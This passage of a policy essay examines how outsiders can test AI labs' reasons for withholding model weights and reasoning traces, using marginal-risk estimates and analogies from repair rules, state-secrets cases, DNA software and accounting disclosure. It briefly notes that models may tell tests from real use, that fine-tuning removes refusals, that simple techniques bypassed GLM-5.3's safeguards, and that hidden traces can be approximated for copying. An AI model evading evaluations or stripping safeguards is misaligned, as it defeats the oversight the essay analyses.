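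The expiry test applies only where the feared harm comes from an ability that other models now supply. A different safety reason could still justify withholding GPT-4o's weights. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, and OpenAI might fear that releasing the weights would let such users run the model with no protection. Kimi K3's coding skill has no bearing on that fear.

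### Honest reasons to keep old weights closed

Releasing a model's weights reveals part of how it was made. Anyone with the weights can see the model's architecture, and the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* notes that researchers may also be able to infer the mix of training data from the model's output. If a lab still uses the same methods, an old model could help rivals copy a new one. Attackers could also study the old model for weaknesses that newer models share, a danger that Bengio and colleagues raised. The first concern is mainly commercial and the second is about safety, so a lab that cites "shared methods" should say which it means.

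A release also costs money. Engineers have to prepare files and software that outsiders can use, lawyers have to write a licence, and someone should test the model for dangers that nobody checked for when it was new. These costs are small compared with the cost of training a model, but a busy lab gets little in return, so it could reasonably say that releasing an old model isn't worth the effort.

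Privacy is a stronger reason. Models memorise some of their training text, and researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed in 2020 that they could extract names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2. A lab that sells access to a model can filter such output, but it cannot filter what a copy produces on someone else's computer. Memorised books and articles create a legal risk too. Özcan and colleagues recognise both privacy and competitive advantage as legitimate reasons for withholding parts of a model.

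None of these reasons makes the original safety claim false. But if a lab said in 2023 that it withheld weights to prevent misuse and now cites privacy, an outsider should ask whether it had privacy in mind in 2023. The privacy claim is easier to check than the misuse claim, because researchers can try to extract personal information through the lab's ordinary paid service.

### Claude Mythos Preview

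Labs sometimes restrict who can use a model, as well as who can get its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Outsiders can compare how a company treats its more and less dangerous models. Anthropic sold its less dangerous models to almost anyone but restricted Mythos Preview, so its access policy changed with the danger. Turning away customers also costs money. But a lab might also restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or because a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, complains that Anthropic seems to treat "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy.

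Anthropic soon put a powerful model, Fable 5, on general sale, and then received a security warning instead of issuing one. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and export controls then forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. A particular vulnerability and a general hacking ability are different risks, so without more evidence it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of believing only its own warnings. The fair comparison is between the evidence Anthropic wanted from the White House and the evidence it offers for its own warnings.

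### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 alarmed American companies and officials, and reports soon suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it had a business reason to sign as well as a principled one.

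OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that had not. All three sell closed models, so their business model alone cannot explain why Anthropic did not sign. But signing did not commit OpenAI or Google to releasing anything, so the signatures are weak evidence of why any of the three keeps its strongest models closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of shielding its business from competition, which Amodei denied.

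Amodei set out his case on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He considers openness irrelevant to this fear. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here because developers lose control of them. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, since terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses a ban would restrict, and he concedes that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

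The letter's signatories concede that this loss of control is a real risk, but they argue that closed models are not safe by default, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that open models let many more people look for flaws and prepare defences. Amodei doubts that this helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccination campaign takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions. The evidence on how much danger released weights add is separate from the question of anyone's motive.

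Techdirt makes the most direct accusation of pretext. It argues that if tests before release can catch dangerous abilities, it does not matter whether a developer acquired those abilities by distillation, so a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper rivals. The argument works against Amodei's second stated fear but overlooks his first. An authoritarian government could train a model in secret and never submit it for testing, and distillation would help it do so with fewer chips. But that first fear is also about national power, so it gives little support to a claim that hiding traces protects the public from criminals.

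*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that releasing open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. It still concludes that the benefits probably outweigh this harm, because such models would help outside researchers work on the larger risk of losing control of AI. A lab that believes its own warnings about open weights could therefore either release them or withhold them.

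Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, objects that Anthropic itself made the letter's argument in June, when the US government ordered it to withdraw Fable 5. But a company can oppose an order to withdraw a model it controls and still worry about models that nobody controls.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Amodei in September to support a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold accepts that Amodei is sincere, and thinks the law would slow AI development at real cost to Anthropic. Amodei's response would be a poor test of his motives, because the law would force companies to release the weights of the models he considers most dangerous, and he could refuse for safety, profit or both.

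Anthropic's oldest models would make a better test. Amodei writes that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", yet Techdirt notes that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. The first Claude models date from 2023, and anyone can now download far more capable models, such as Kimi K3. Amodei is writing about what governments should restrict, and he does not explain why Anthropic withholds those early weights. The company may have a good reason, such as privacy or methods it still uses. If it cites misuse, it should be able to name something harmful that Claude 2 can do and Kimi K3 cannot.

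## Testing the feared harm and looking for narrower measures

A lab may keep an old model's weights closed to prevent misuse even though anyone can download a better model. To find out whether the secrecy still protects anyone, an outsider has to estimate how much harm a release would add. Much of the evidence is about what criminals can already do, so the outsider does not need the lab's memos. If the harm is real, the lab might be able to prevent it while withholding less.

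### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a disclosure adds to what is already possible. Estimating it means comparing two futures that differ only in whether the lab discloses the item.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Criminals already use other open-weight models and would carry out 40 serious break-ins with them next year. If the lab publishes, they would carry out 44. The marginal risk of publishing is the four extra break-ins, even if the criminals use the lab's model for all 44. If companies also used the weights to repair flaws, and so prevented three of the 44, the net increase would be one.

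These numbers are invented, and in real cases people disagree most about the baseline, meaning what criminals could do if the lab published nothing. The baseline rises quickly. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result on its narrower hacking tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By this measure, closed weights had kept that level of skill from the public for about four months. A lab that cites hacking as its reason for secrecy should therefore say how long it expects its lead over open models to last.

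If a lab cannot show that disclosure would add harm, its secrecy claim is unsupported. This doesn't show that the lab is insincere, because its staff may honestly fear something they have not measured or have evidence they have not published. It also doesn't prove that disclosure is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

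A lack of known attacks is also hard to interpret. Z.ai released the weights of a stronger model, GLM-5.3, around the end of August 2026. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned on Anthropic's behalf, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete software attacks by itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by 6 October (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against a prediction of immediate disaster but not against much else, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. That is right when only weeks have passed, but if equally capable open models circulated for years without serious attacks, the feared harm would look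 much less likely.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of its open-weight models

OpenAI studied the marginal risk of its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in August 2025. Other developers had mostly tested whether their open-weight models refused harmful requests. Such tests reveal little about the danger of a release, because an attacker can train a downloaded model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

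They compared the altered model with three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the paid service.

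On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Before the alteration, however, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of OpenAI's tests. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

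Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might slightly increase the biological capability that was openly available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found the altered model below the High level in both fields.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates the danger that gpt-oss added. On the other hand, gpt-oss may have looked too safe because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks. Some results also had margins of error of several points. OpenAI had a reason to welcome a low estimate because it wanted to release the model, and its own researchers ran the study, with SecureBio as a partner for some of the biology tests.

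Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one. In the invented example, publishing the weights raised the number of break-ins by 10%, from 40 to 44 a year. If ten labs in turn each caused a 10% rise, there would be about 104 break-ins a year, although each lab could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. A lab can therefore reasonably refuse a release with a low marginal risk, as long as it says that it is worried about the total risk.

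OpenAI's numbers are out of date, but its method is still useful. A lab that keeps an old model closed could alter it in the same way, compare it with today's open models and publish the scores without revealing how it did the training.

### Whether hiding traces prevents copying

OpenAI now says it hides reasoning traces to protect the public from distillation. Any lab that gives this reason is claiming both that hiding traces makes a model harder to copy and that copying endangers the public.

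Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether hiding a model's reasoning traces makes the model harder to copy in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen, on different kinds of output from DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces are public. They also had another model write substitute traces using only the questions R1 was given and its answers and summaries. The table gives Qwen's scores on a set of difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

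| What Qwen trained on | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28.3 |
| R1's answers | 21.6 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0 |
| R1's answers and substitute traces | 36.3 |
| R1's answers and real traces | 43.7 |

The labs are right that traces are useful to someone copying a model. The real traces helped most, while answers and summaries alone made Qwen worse. But the substitute traces gave about half the benefit of the real ones, so hiding the traces only partly protected R1. On a programming test, the substitutes helped Qwen only slightly and made another small model, Llama, worse.

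Zhang and colleagues then tried to copy OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden, by asking it 10,000 questions at a cost of about $173. Trained on the best substitute traces, Qwen scored 43.7% on the science problems. It scored the same after training on R1's free public traces, so on this test the copier gained nothing from OpenAI's model that it couldn't have got from R1's traces. On a mathematics test, the substitutes did somewhat better than R1's traces, by 76.0% to 72.2%. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the hidden model is much stronger than any model the copier already has. Hiding traces is therefore easier to justify for a lab's best model than for a cheap one that open models have caught up with.

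None of these tests measured a dangerous ability. Copying a model becomes a safety harm if the copy can do something dangerous, lacks the original's safeguards, and reaches people who could not have got the same ability elsewhere. If a rival copies a model to sell a cheaper mathematics tutor, the harm is only commercial. A lab could test for the safety harm by making small copies of its own model and measuring their skill at hacking or biology.

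The case of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, partly supports both sides. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused the company of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests such copying may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, Moonshot copied general skill more successfully than dangerous skill, and most of the damage was to Anthropic's business.

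But general skill can become dangerous with more training. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was far better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this ability grew out of broad training that included some security material, although Moonshot had not set out to train the model to hack. A lab could therefore argue that a copier gets a head start on dangerous abilities even if it copies none of them directly. To support that argument, the lab would have to estimate how much time the copying saved.

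### Security through obscurity

Labs that keep model internals secret often say that attackers could use the details. The debate over this kind of reason began with the designers of secret codes, before computer security existed. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy stole the system, and that only the key, which its owner can easily change, should have to remain secret. Security experts now use the term "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism, when a system is protected mainly by hiding how it works.

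Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They accept that hiding how a well-defended system is built can make it harder to attack, because the attacker has to work that out first. But they argue that relying on secrecy as the main defence is a mistake, because it creates a false sense of security and leaves flaws in place for attackers to find. Secrecy also prevents honest researchers from finding those flaws first, and other designers from learning to avoid them.

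An outsider can use Kerckhoffs's principle to question a lab that won't describe how it detects dangerous requests. If the detector would still work after attackers learned its general design, the lab has little safety reason to hide that design. If the detector would fail, the lab may have good reason to keep quiet for now, but the public has reason to worry, because former employees could reveal the design and attackers could work it out by experimenting. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. A lab could likewise treat its secrecy as temporary and say when it expects to have a sturdier detector.

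The comparison with computer security has limits. Publishing a design improves security only if people study it and the developer fixes the flaws they find, as the security expert Bruce Schneier has noted of open-source software. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, but a weakness that a model acquired in training may be hard to remove without creating others. A lab therefore has a better case for a long delay than most software companies.

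Kerckhoffs's principle also has little bearing on training methods, because a reader who learns how to train a model with dangerous skills might be able to build one, whereas learning how a lock works doesn't give anyone a weapon. For these secrets, an outsider should go back to marginal risk and find out who has enough chips, data and staff to use the method, and whether they already have something as good.

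### Safety reasons for restricting repairs

Manufacturers that keep spare parts, manuals and diagnostic software from independent repairers are in a similar position to labs. They say the restriction keeps people safe, and they also profit from it, because customers have to come to them for repairs.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, held a public workshop and asked for data to examine manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs. *Nixing the Fix*, its May 2021 report to Congress, found "scant evidence" for those reasons. Manufacturers argued, for instance, that careless repairs could cause lithium-ion batteries to catch fire. The Commission did not dispute that batteries can burn, but it found that manufacturers had given no factual evidence that their authorised repairers took more care than independent ones. It also found no evidence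 that independent shops were more likely to misuse the private data on customers' devices.

The Commission was in effect looking for a marginal risk, meaning extra battery fires at independent shops compared with authorised repairers. The total number of fires could not justify the restriction, because authorised repairers might cause them too. The Commission also looked at the car industry, where manufacturers had agreed in 2014 to give independent garages much of the repair information and tools that dealers had. It found the safety reasons unsupported but did not accuse the manufacturers of lying.

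In *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), the Ninth Circuit found a pretext. Kodak had stopped selling photocopier parts to independent companies that competed with its repair service, and those companies sued under competition law. Kodak at first said it wanted to guarantee good repairs, since customers might blame its machines for other companies' bad work. In 1992 the Supreme Court doubted this reason when it allowed the case to go to trial, because Kodak let customers repair their own machines, and those customers might just as easily blame Kodak for their mistakes.

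After losing before a jury, Kodak argued on appeal that it had been protecting its patents and copyrights. The Ninth Circuit presumed that this was a valid reason, but held that evidence of pretext could overcome the presumption. Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents did not cross his mind when the company adopted its policy of refusing to sell parts. The policy also covered patented and unpatented parts alike, though only 65 of the thousands of parts the machines needed were patented. The judges upheld the finding that Kodak had broken the law. In 2000, however, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, refused in a similar case against Xerox to consider a patent holder's motives.

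A lab that withholds a thousand-page set of test results because ten pages would help an attacker is in much the same position as Kodak with its 65 patents. The excess secrecy doesn't prove a hidden motive, since withholding everything is easier than sorting the pages. An outsider should therefore ask how much work the sorting would take. For reasoning traces, it may not take much. In early 2025 Anthropic displayed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and encrypted only the rare harmful passages.

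### Narrower measures for labs

A narrower measure prevents the feared harm while withholding less. The table lists four that an outsider might propose, with the best reply a lab could give to each.

| Measure | What outsiders would get | How a lab could answer that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole item, later | Defenders need longer than the delay, and nobody can recall published weights |
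| Summaries or rewritten traces | Most of the reasoning, in other words | Rivals can still learn from them |
| Access for vetted researchers | The whole item, for a few people | One of them could leak it, or thieves could steal it |
| Removing dangerous training data | The weights | The model learns the skill anyway, or attackers teach it again |

A lab can't justify full secrecy just by showing that a narrower measure is imperfect, because full secrecy is usually imperfect too. Suppose hiding traces completely would prevent 60% of the harm from copying, and rewriting them would prevent 50%. The lab should then explain why preventing another 10% of the harm justifies withholding the traces from every user.

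Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. The delay did not produce strong safeguards, as Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

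Anthropic can cite a more productive delay. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities. A delay of that length helps against hacking because companies can repair software in weeks or months. It would help less against biological weapons if new vaccines take years.

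The reason for a delay weakens once the delay has served its purpose. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That small gap makes hacking a poor reason to keep the weights of Mythos Preview secret now, though Anthropic may fear other abilities. Anthropic gains when people worry about open-weight rivals, but its announcement that similar models had arrived also weakened one of its own reasons for secrecy.

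A lab can give users more than a summary without giving them the exact trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes using a small extra model to rewrite traces so that people can still follow them but other models learn less from them. On a mathematics competition, a copying model scored 46.88 after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.17 after training on the originals. A lab could fairly answer that this reduction is modest. It could add that a copier can ignore the rewritten trace and make a substitute from the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. But that second reply also weakens the case for hiding traces completely, because a copier can make the same substitute when the trace is hidden.

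**Vetted access.** OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and both have let outside evaluators work inside the company, so they evidently trust some outsiders with dangerous abilities. Access through the lab's own computers is safer than handing over the weights because the lab can watch what a researcher does and stop it. A lab that refuses all access should explain why supervised use would also be too dangerous. It might truthfully answer that it lacks the staff to check applicants, but it would then be refusing because of cost rather than danger.

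**Removing dangerous data.** Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. It had removed security-related material from two stages of training, kept general programming tasks, and then tested the model in-house on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

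| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more than Kimi K3. How useful the cuts were depends on which model is the baseline. Without them, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been better at these tasks than DeepSeek's rival open model, and with them it was slightly worse. The total danger remained high, but on Moonshot's figures a fairly small reduction was enough to keep the release from raising the highest score among these open models.

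According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This argument is weaker than the comparison with DeepSeek, because the owner of a closed model keeps control over its use. Maier also notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, which rests on an internal test. Publishing the weights lets others test the released model, but not the version trained without the cuts.

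A lab that rejects data removal can cite OpenAI's experience as well. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. But halving the data shows little about what removing nearly all of it would do. Removal may also make a model worse at legitimate work, such as defending networks or studying diseases.

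Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the data. If a lab says filtering could never make its weights safe to release, it could support that claim with the two scores, which would not help an attacker.

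## What earlier secrecy claims turned out to hide

If a lab refuses to publish even the scores that would show whether its secrecy prevents harm, outsiders can look at older secrecy claims that later proved true or false. Judges, officials and accounting rules have forced the release of many documents that someone had called too sensitive to share. Often only part of the material had needed protection, and some of it recorded mistakes.

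### The B-29 accident report

On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that it could not release the report "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members instead.

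In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three men killed in an Air Force plane crash sued the government, which refused to hand over the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that the plane had been testing secret equipment, so there was a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention it. The widows then settled for 75% of what the trial judge had awarded them. American courts still rely on the ruling when the government withholds military secrets from a lawsuit.

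In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and she ordered the report. It mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court*. The same group's *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record* says that the report blamed the crash on errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and that the secret project had nothing to do with the crash.

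The families sued for the rest of the money, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (opinion by Judge Aldisert, 2005). To prove fraud on a court, the families needed "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" of intentional deception. Because they were in effect alleging perjury, they also had to show that the Air Force's sworn statements had no reasonable truthful reading.

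The case depended on what the word "its" referred to. The Air Force Secretary had written that the plane carried confidential equipment, and had objected to disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families thought "its" referred to the equipment, which the report barely mentioned. Aldisert thought it more naturally referred to the plane, as the widows' own lawyers had assumed in the 1950s. On that reading, the claim covered the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss.

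A secrecy claim can pass this test and still be badly exaggerated. Aldisert noted that the report named the electronics squadron and disclosed that the mission needed a plane able to fly at 20,000 feet or more. He added that nobody can be sure which details would have interested a Soviet spy. But the Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 and displayed its version in public in 1947. The Air Force could also have blacked out the few lines about the mission and released the rest. The report would have helped the widows prove negligence, which gave the Air Force a motive to withhold it, but this does not prove that officials acted on that motive.

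### New York's DNA software

From 2011 New York City's medical examiner used a program called FST to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture from several people. Its results featured in about 1,350 criminal cases. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the office said it was proprietary. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni was the first judge to order the office to give a defence team the code, but she barred the team from discussing it. A flaw in FST later helped the defence in *State v. Pickett*.

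The news organisation ProPublica requested the code under New York's public records law in July 2017. This time the office refused, saying that disclosure would endanger its computer systems, and it rejected ProPublica's appeal in August. But when ProPublica then asked Caproni to unseal the code, the office did not object. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that she lifted her order in October.

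The office thus dropped its security objection in about two months. It had stopped using FST at the start of 2017, before it raised the objection, so the program's retirement does not explain the change. Its lawyers may have decided that the fight was not worth the trouble, but if the office had believed that publication would expose its computers to attack, it would probably have told the judge.

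The code contained a function that the office had never disclosed. FST compared DNA at 15 places where people's genes vary. The function dropped a place from the calculation if the variants found there in a sample together accounted for at least 97% of those in any one of four population groups. Nearly everyone would match at such a place, so a mismatch there means much more than a match. The function could therefore discard evidence that a suspect was innocent.

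In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the 439 DNA mixtures the office had used to validate FST. The function dropped data from 104 of them. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, making 28,000 comparisons. The function turned a correct exclusion into a false match in five comparisons and corrected a false match in four. Overall, it skewed innocent people's results towards a match, but the researchers called the number of affected results modest.

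The researchers found no evidence that the office had meant to harm defendants. It had added the function within months of FST's launch to work around a fault, and did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An official later said the change "did not affect the methodology". The finding about intent deserves some weight because the researchers had reason to be critical: they included two defence lawyers and the expert who had reviewed the code for the defence. Here secrecy hid a careless repair that the office apparently considered trivial. An AI lab's staff could just as sincerely consider a flaw in a safety test trivial, and outsiders would still need to know about it.

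### Classified documents on appeal

The best-documented cases of overturned secrecy claims come from the US government. Anyone can ask a federal agency to declassify a document. If the agency refuses and then rejects an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the intelligence leadership, the National Archives and the White House. They have strong reasons to take secrecy seriously, so a decision to overrule an agency is evidence that its secrecy claim was unjustified.

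The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP, 2019) reported that it had decided on 3,168 documents since 1996. It declassified 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the agency's classification of the other 25%. The panel upheld agencies on 15 of the first 96 documents it considered (16%), according to the White House's *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Documents* (1998), but on 47% in 2019.

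The share declassified also depends on whether one counts documents or pages. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the office that oversees classification, records that the panel declassified 20 of 33 documents (61%) in full that year. Those documents were short and made up only 32% of the pages.

A reversal does not prove that the agency was wrong to classify the document originally. One of the appeals decided in 2024 had a case number from 2014 and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Information that could have endangered lives in 1961 may have been harmless by 2014, and was even more likely to be harmless by 2024. The panel decided 14 appeals that year and had about 1,200 waiting, so many other documents will be much older by the time it reads them.

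The table compares the panel's record with the agencies' own reviews in fiscal year 2016, using figures from infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017).

| Review | Amount reviewed | Released in full | Released in part | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agencies, without a request for a particular document | 102.2 million pages | 43% | Not reported | Up to 57% |
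| By agencies, after a request | 248,413 pages | 47% | 37% | 15% |
| By the panel, after an agency refused (1996–2019) | 3,168 documents | 32% | 43% | 25% |

Agencies released at least part of 85% of the requested pages. The panel therefore mostly reviews material that agencies refused to release, and it still found something to release in three quarters of the documents.

Careless classification explains some of this. ISOO checked nine of the guides that tell officials what to classify and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. An official who follows such a guide may mark a harmless page secret without wanting to hide anything. LLRX's *Unlocking History* points out that the panel's decisions set no precedent and come without a published explanation, so they do little to correct careless classification.

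### Business results that companies had merged

None of these cases shows how often people keep secrets for a reason other than the one they give. Accounting researchers have come closer to measuring this, thanks to a change in the rules for American companies that run several kinds of business.

Suppose a company has a chemicals division that earns 25% a year on its assets and a toy division of the same size that earns 3%. If the company reports them as one business, readers see a return of 14%. This keeps rivals from learning how profitable chemicals are and shareholders from learning how badly the managers are running the toy division. The company can say it merged the figures to keep information from competitors, but it would publish the same number if the managers wanted to hide the toy division's poor results.

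Until the late 1990s, an accounting standard called SFAS 14 gave managers wide discretion to combine businesses in their financial reports. Its replacement, SFAS 131, made them report results for the divisions, or segments, that senior managers used to run the company. Companies that objected warned that the new standard would help their competitors.

Companies also had to restate earlier results under the new standard, so researchers could compare two reports of the same year's results. In *The impact of SFAS no. 131 on information and monitoring*, Berger and Hann (2003) collected the restated figures by hand and found that companies now reported more segments in more detail. In *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, Ettredge (2006) found that the reported profits of a company's segments differed more from each other. Merging segments had evidently hidden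 differences in profit, but either motive could explain that.

In 2007 Berger and Hann used restated data to test why managers had hidden some business segments. They measured whether each hidden segment had earned unusually high profits, which would suggest that managers feared rivals, or unusually low profits, which would suggest that they feared shareholders. The evidence supported fear of shareholders but was mixed on fear of rivals.

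Christine Botosan and Mary Stanford reached a different conclusion in 2005 after studying companies that had reported only one segment under the old standard and had to reveal others under the new one. According to *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, the segments they examined were in less competitive industries, where a company has more to lose if new rivals arrive. That supports the reason the companies gave.

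The two results can both be true. Botosan and Stanford looked at how much competition a segment faced, while Berger and Hann looked at how well it performed, and a badly run division can lose money even in an industry with few rivals. The samples also differed, and a company that reports a single segment may have different reasons for combining its segments than one that reports several.

Daniel Bens, Philip Berger and Steven Monahan obtained better data for a 2011 study. The US Census Bureau let them compare its confidential figures on individual factories with what the factories' owners had published. They grouped each company's factories by industry and checked whether the company reported each group separately or merged it into a larger one. They could also study businesses that companies were still hiding, not just those that a new rule had exposed.

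Bens and colleagues found that both motives made merging segments more likely among companies that reported several, but they found no evidence that managers of companies reporting only one segment were hiding poor performance from shareholders. This fits Botosan and Stanford's result for single-segment companies and suggests that the choice of sample explains part of the disagreement.

These studies find patterns across many companies and cannot identify which managers were insincere. They also concern profits, not safety. But they make it reasonable to ask whether an AI lab that calls its safety tests too sensitive to publish fears that competitors will copy good tests, or that customers will notice poor results.

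### Redacted contracts

American companies must publish their important contracts, but may black out some terms, such as prices. Until April 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC for permission and explain why disclosure would hurt it. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson reported in 2016 that almost 40% of companies selling shares to the public for the first time had redacted information from their filings. Those that did tended to sell their shares at a larger discount to the first-day market price. Redaction therefore seems to have cost these companies money, which is some evidence that many of them had secrets worth protecting.

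Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts they file with the SEC without asking permission first. SEC staff still check some filings and can demand the unredacted contract. California's and New York's AI laws also let developers make their own redactions, but neither state has comparable staff who routinely check them.

The change lets researchers compare redactions made with and without prior approval, but a simple count would be misleading. Applying for approval took time and lawyers' fees, so an honest company might redact more once it no longer had to apply. An increase would be more suspicious if it came mainly from companies that soon reported bad news about the contracts they had redacted. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI labs if a later incident or audit revealed what a redacted passage contained.

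### Why exposed secrets are a biased sample

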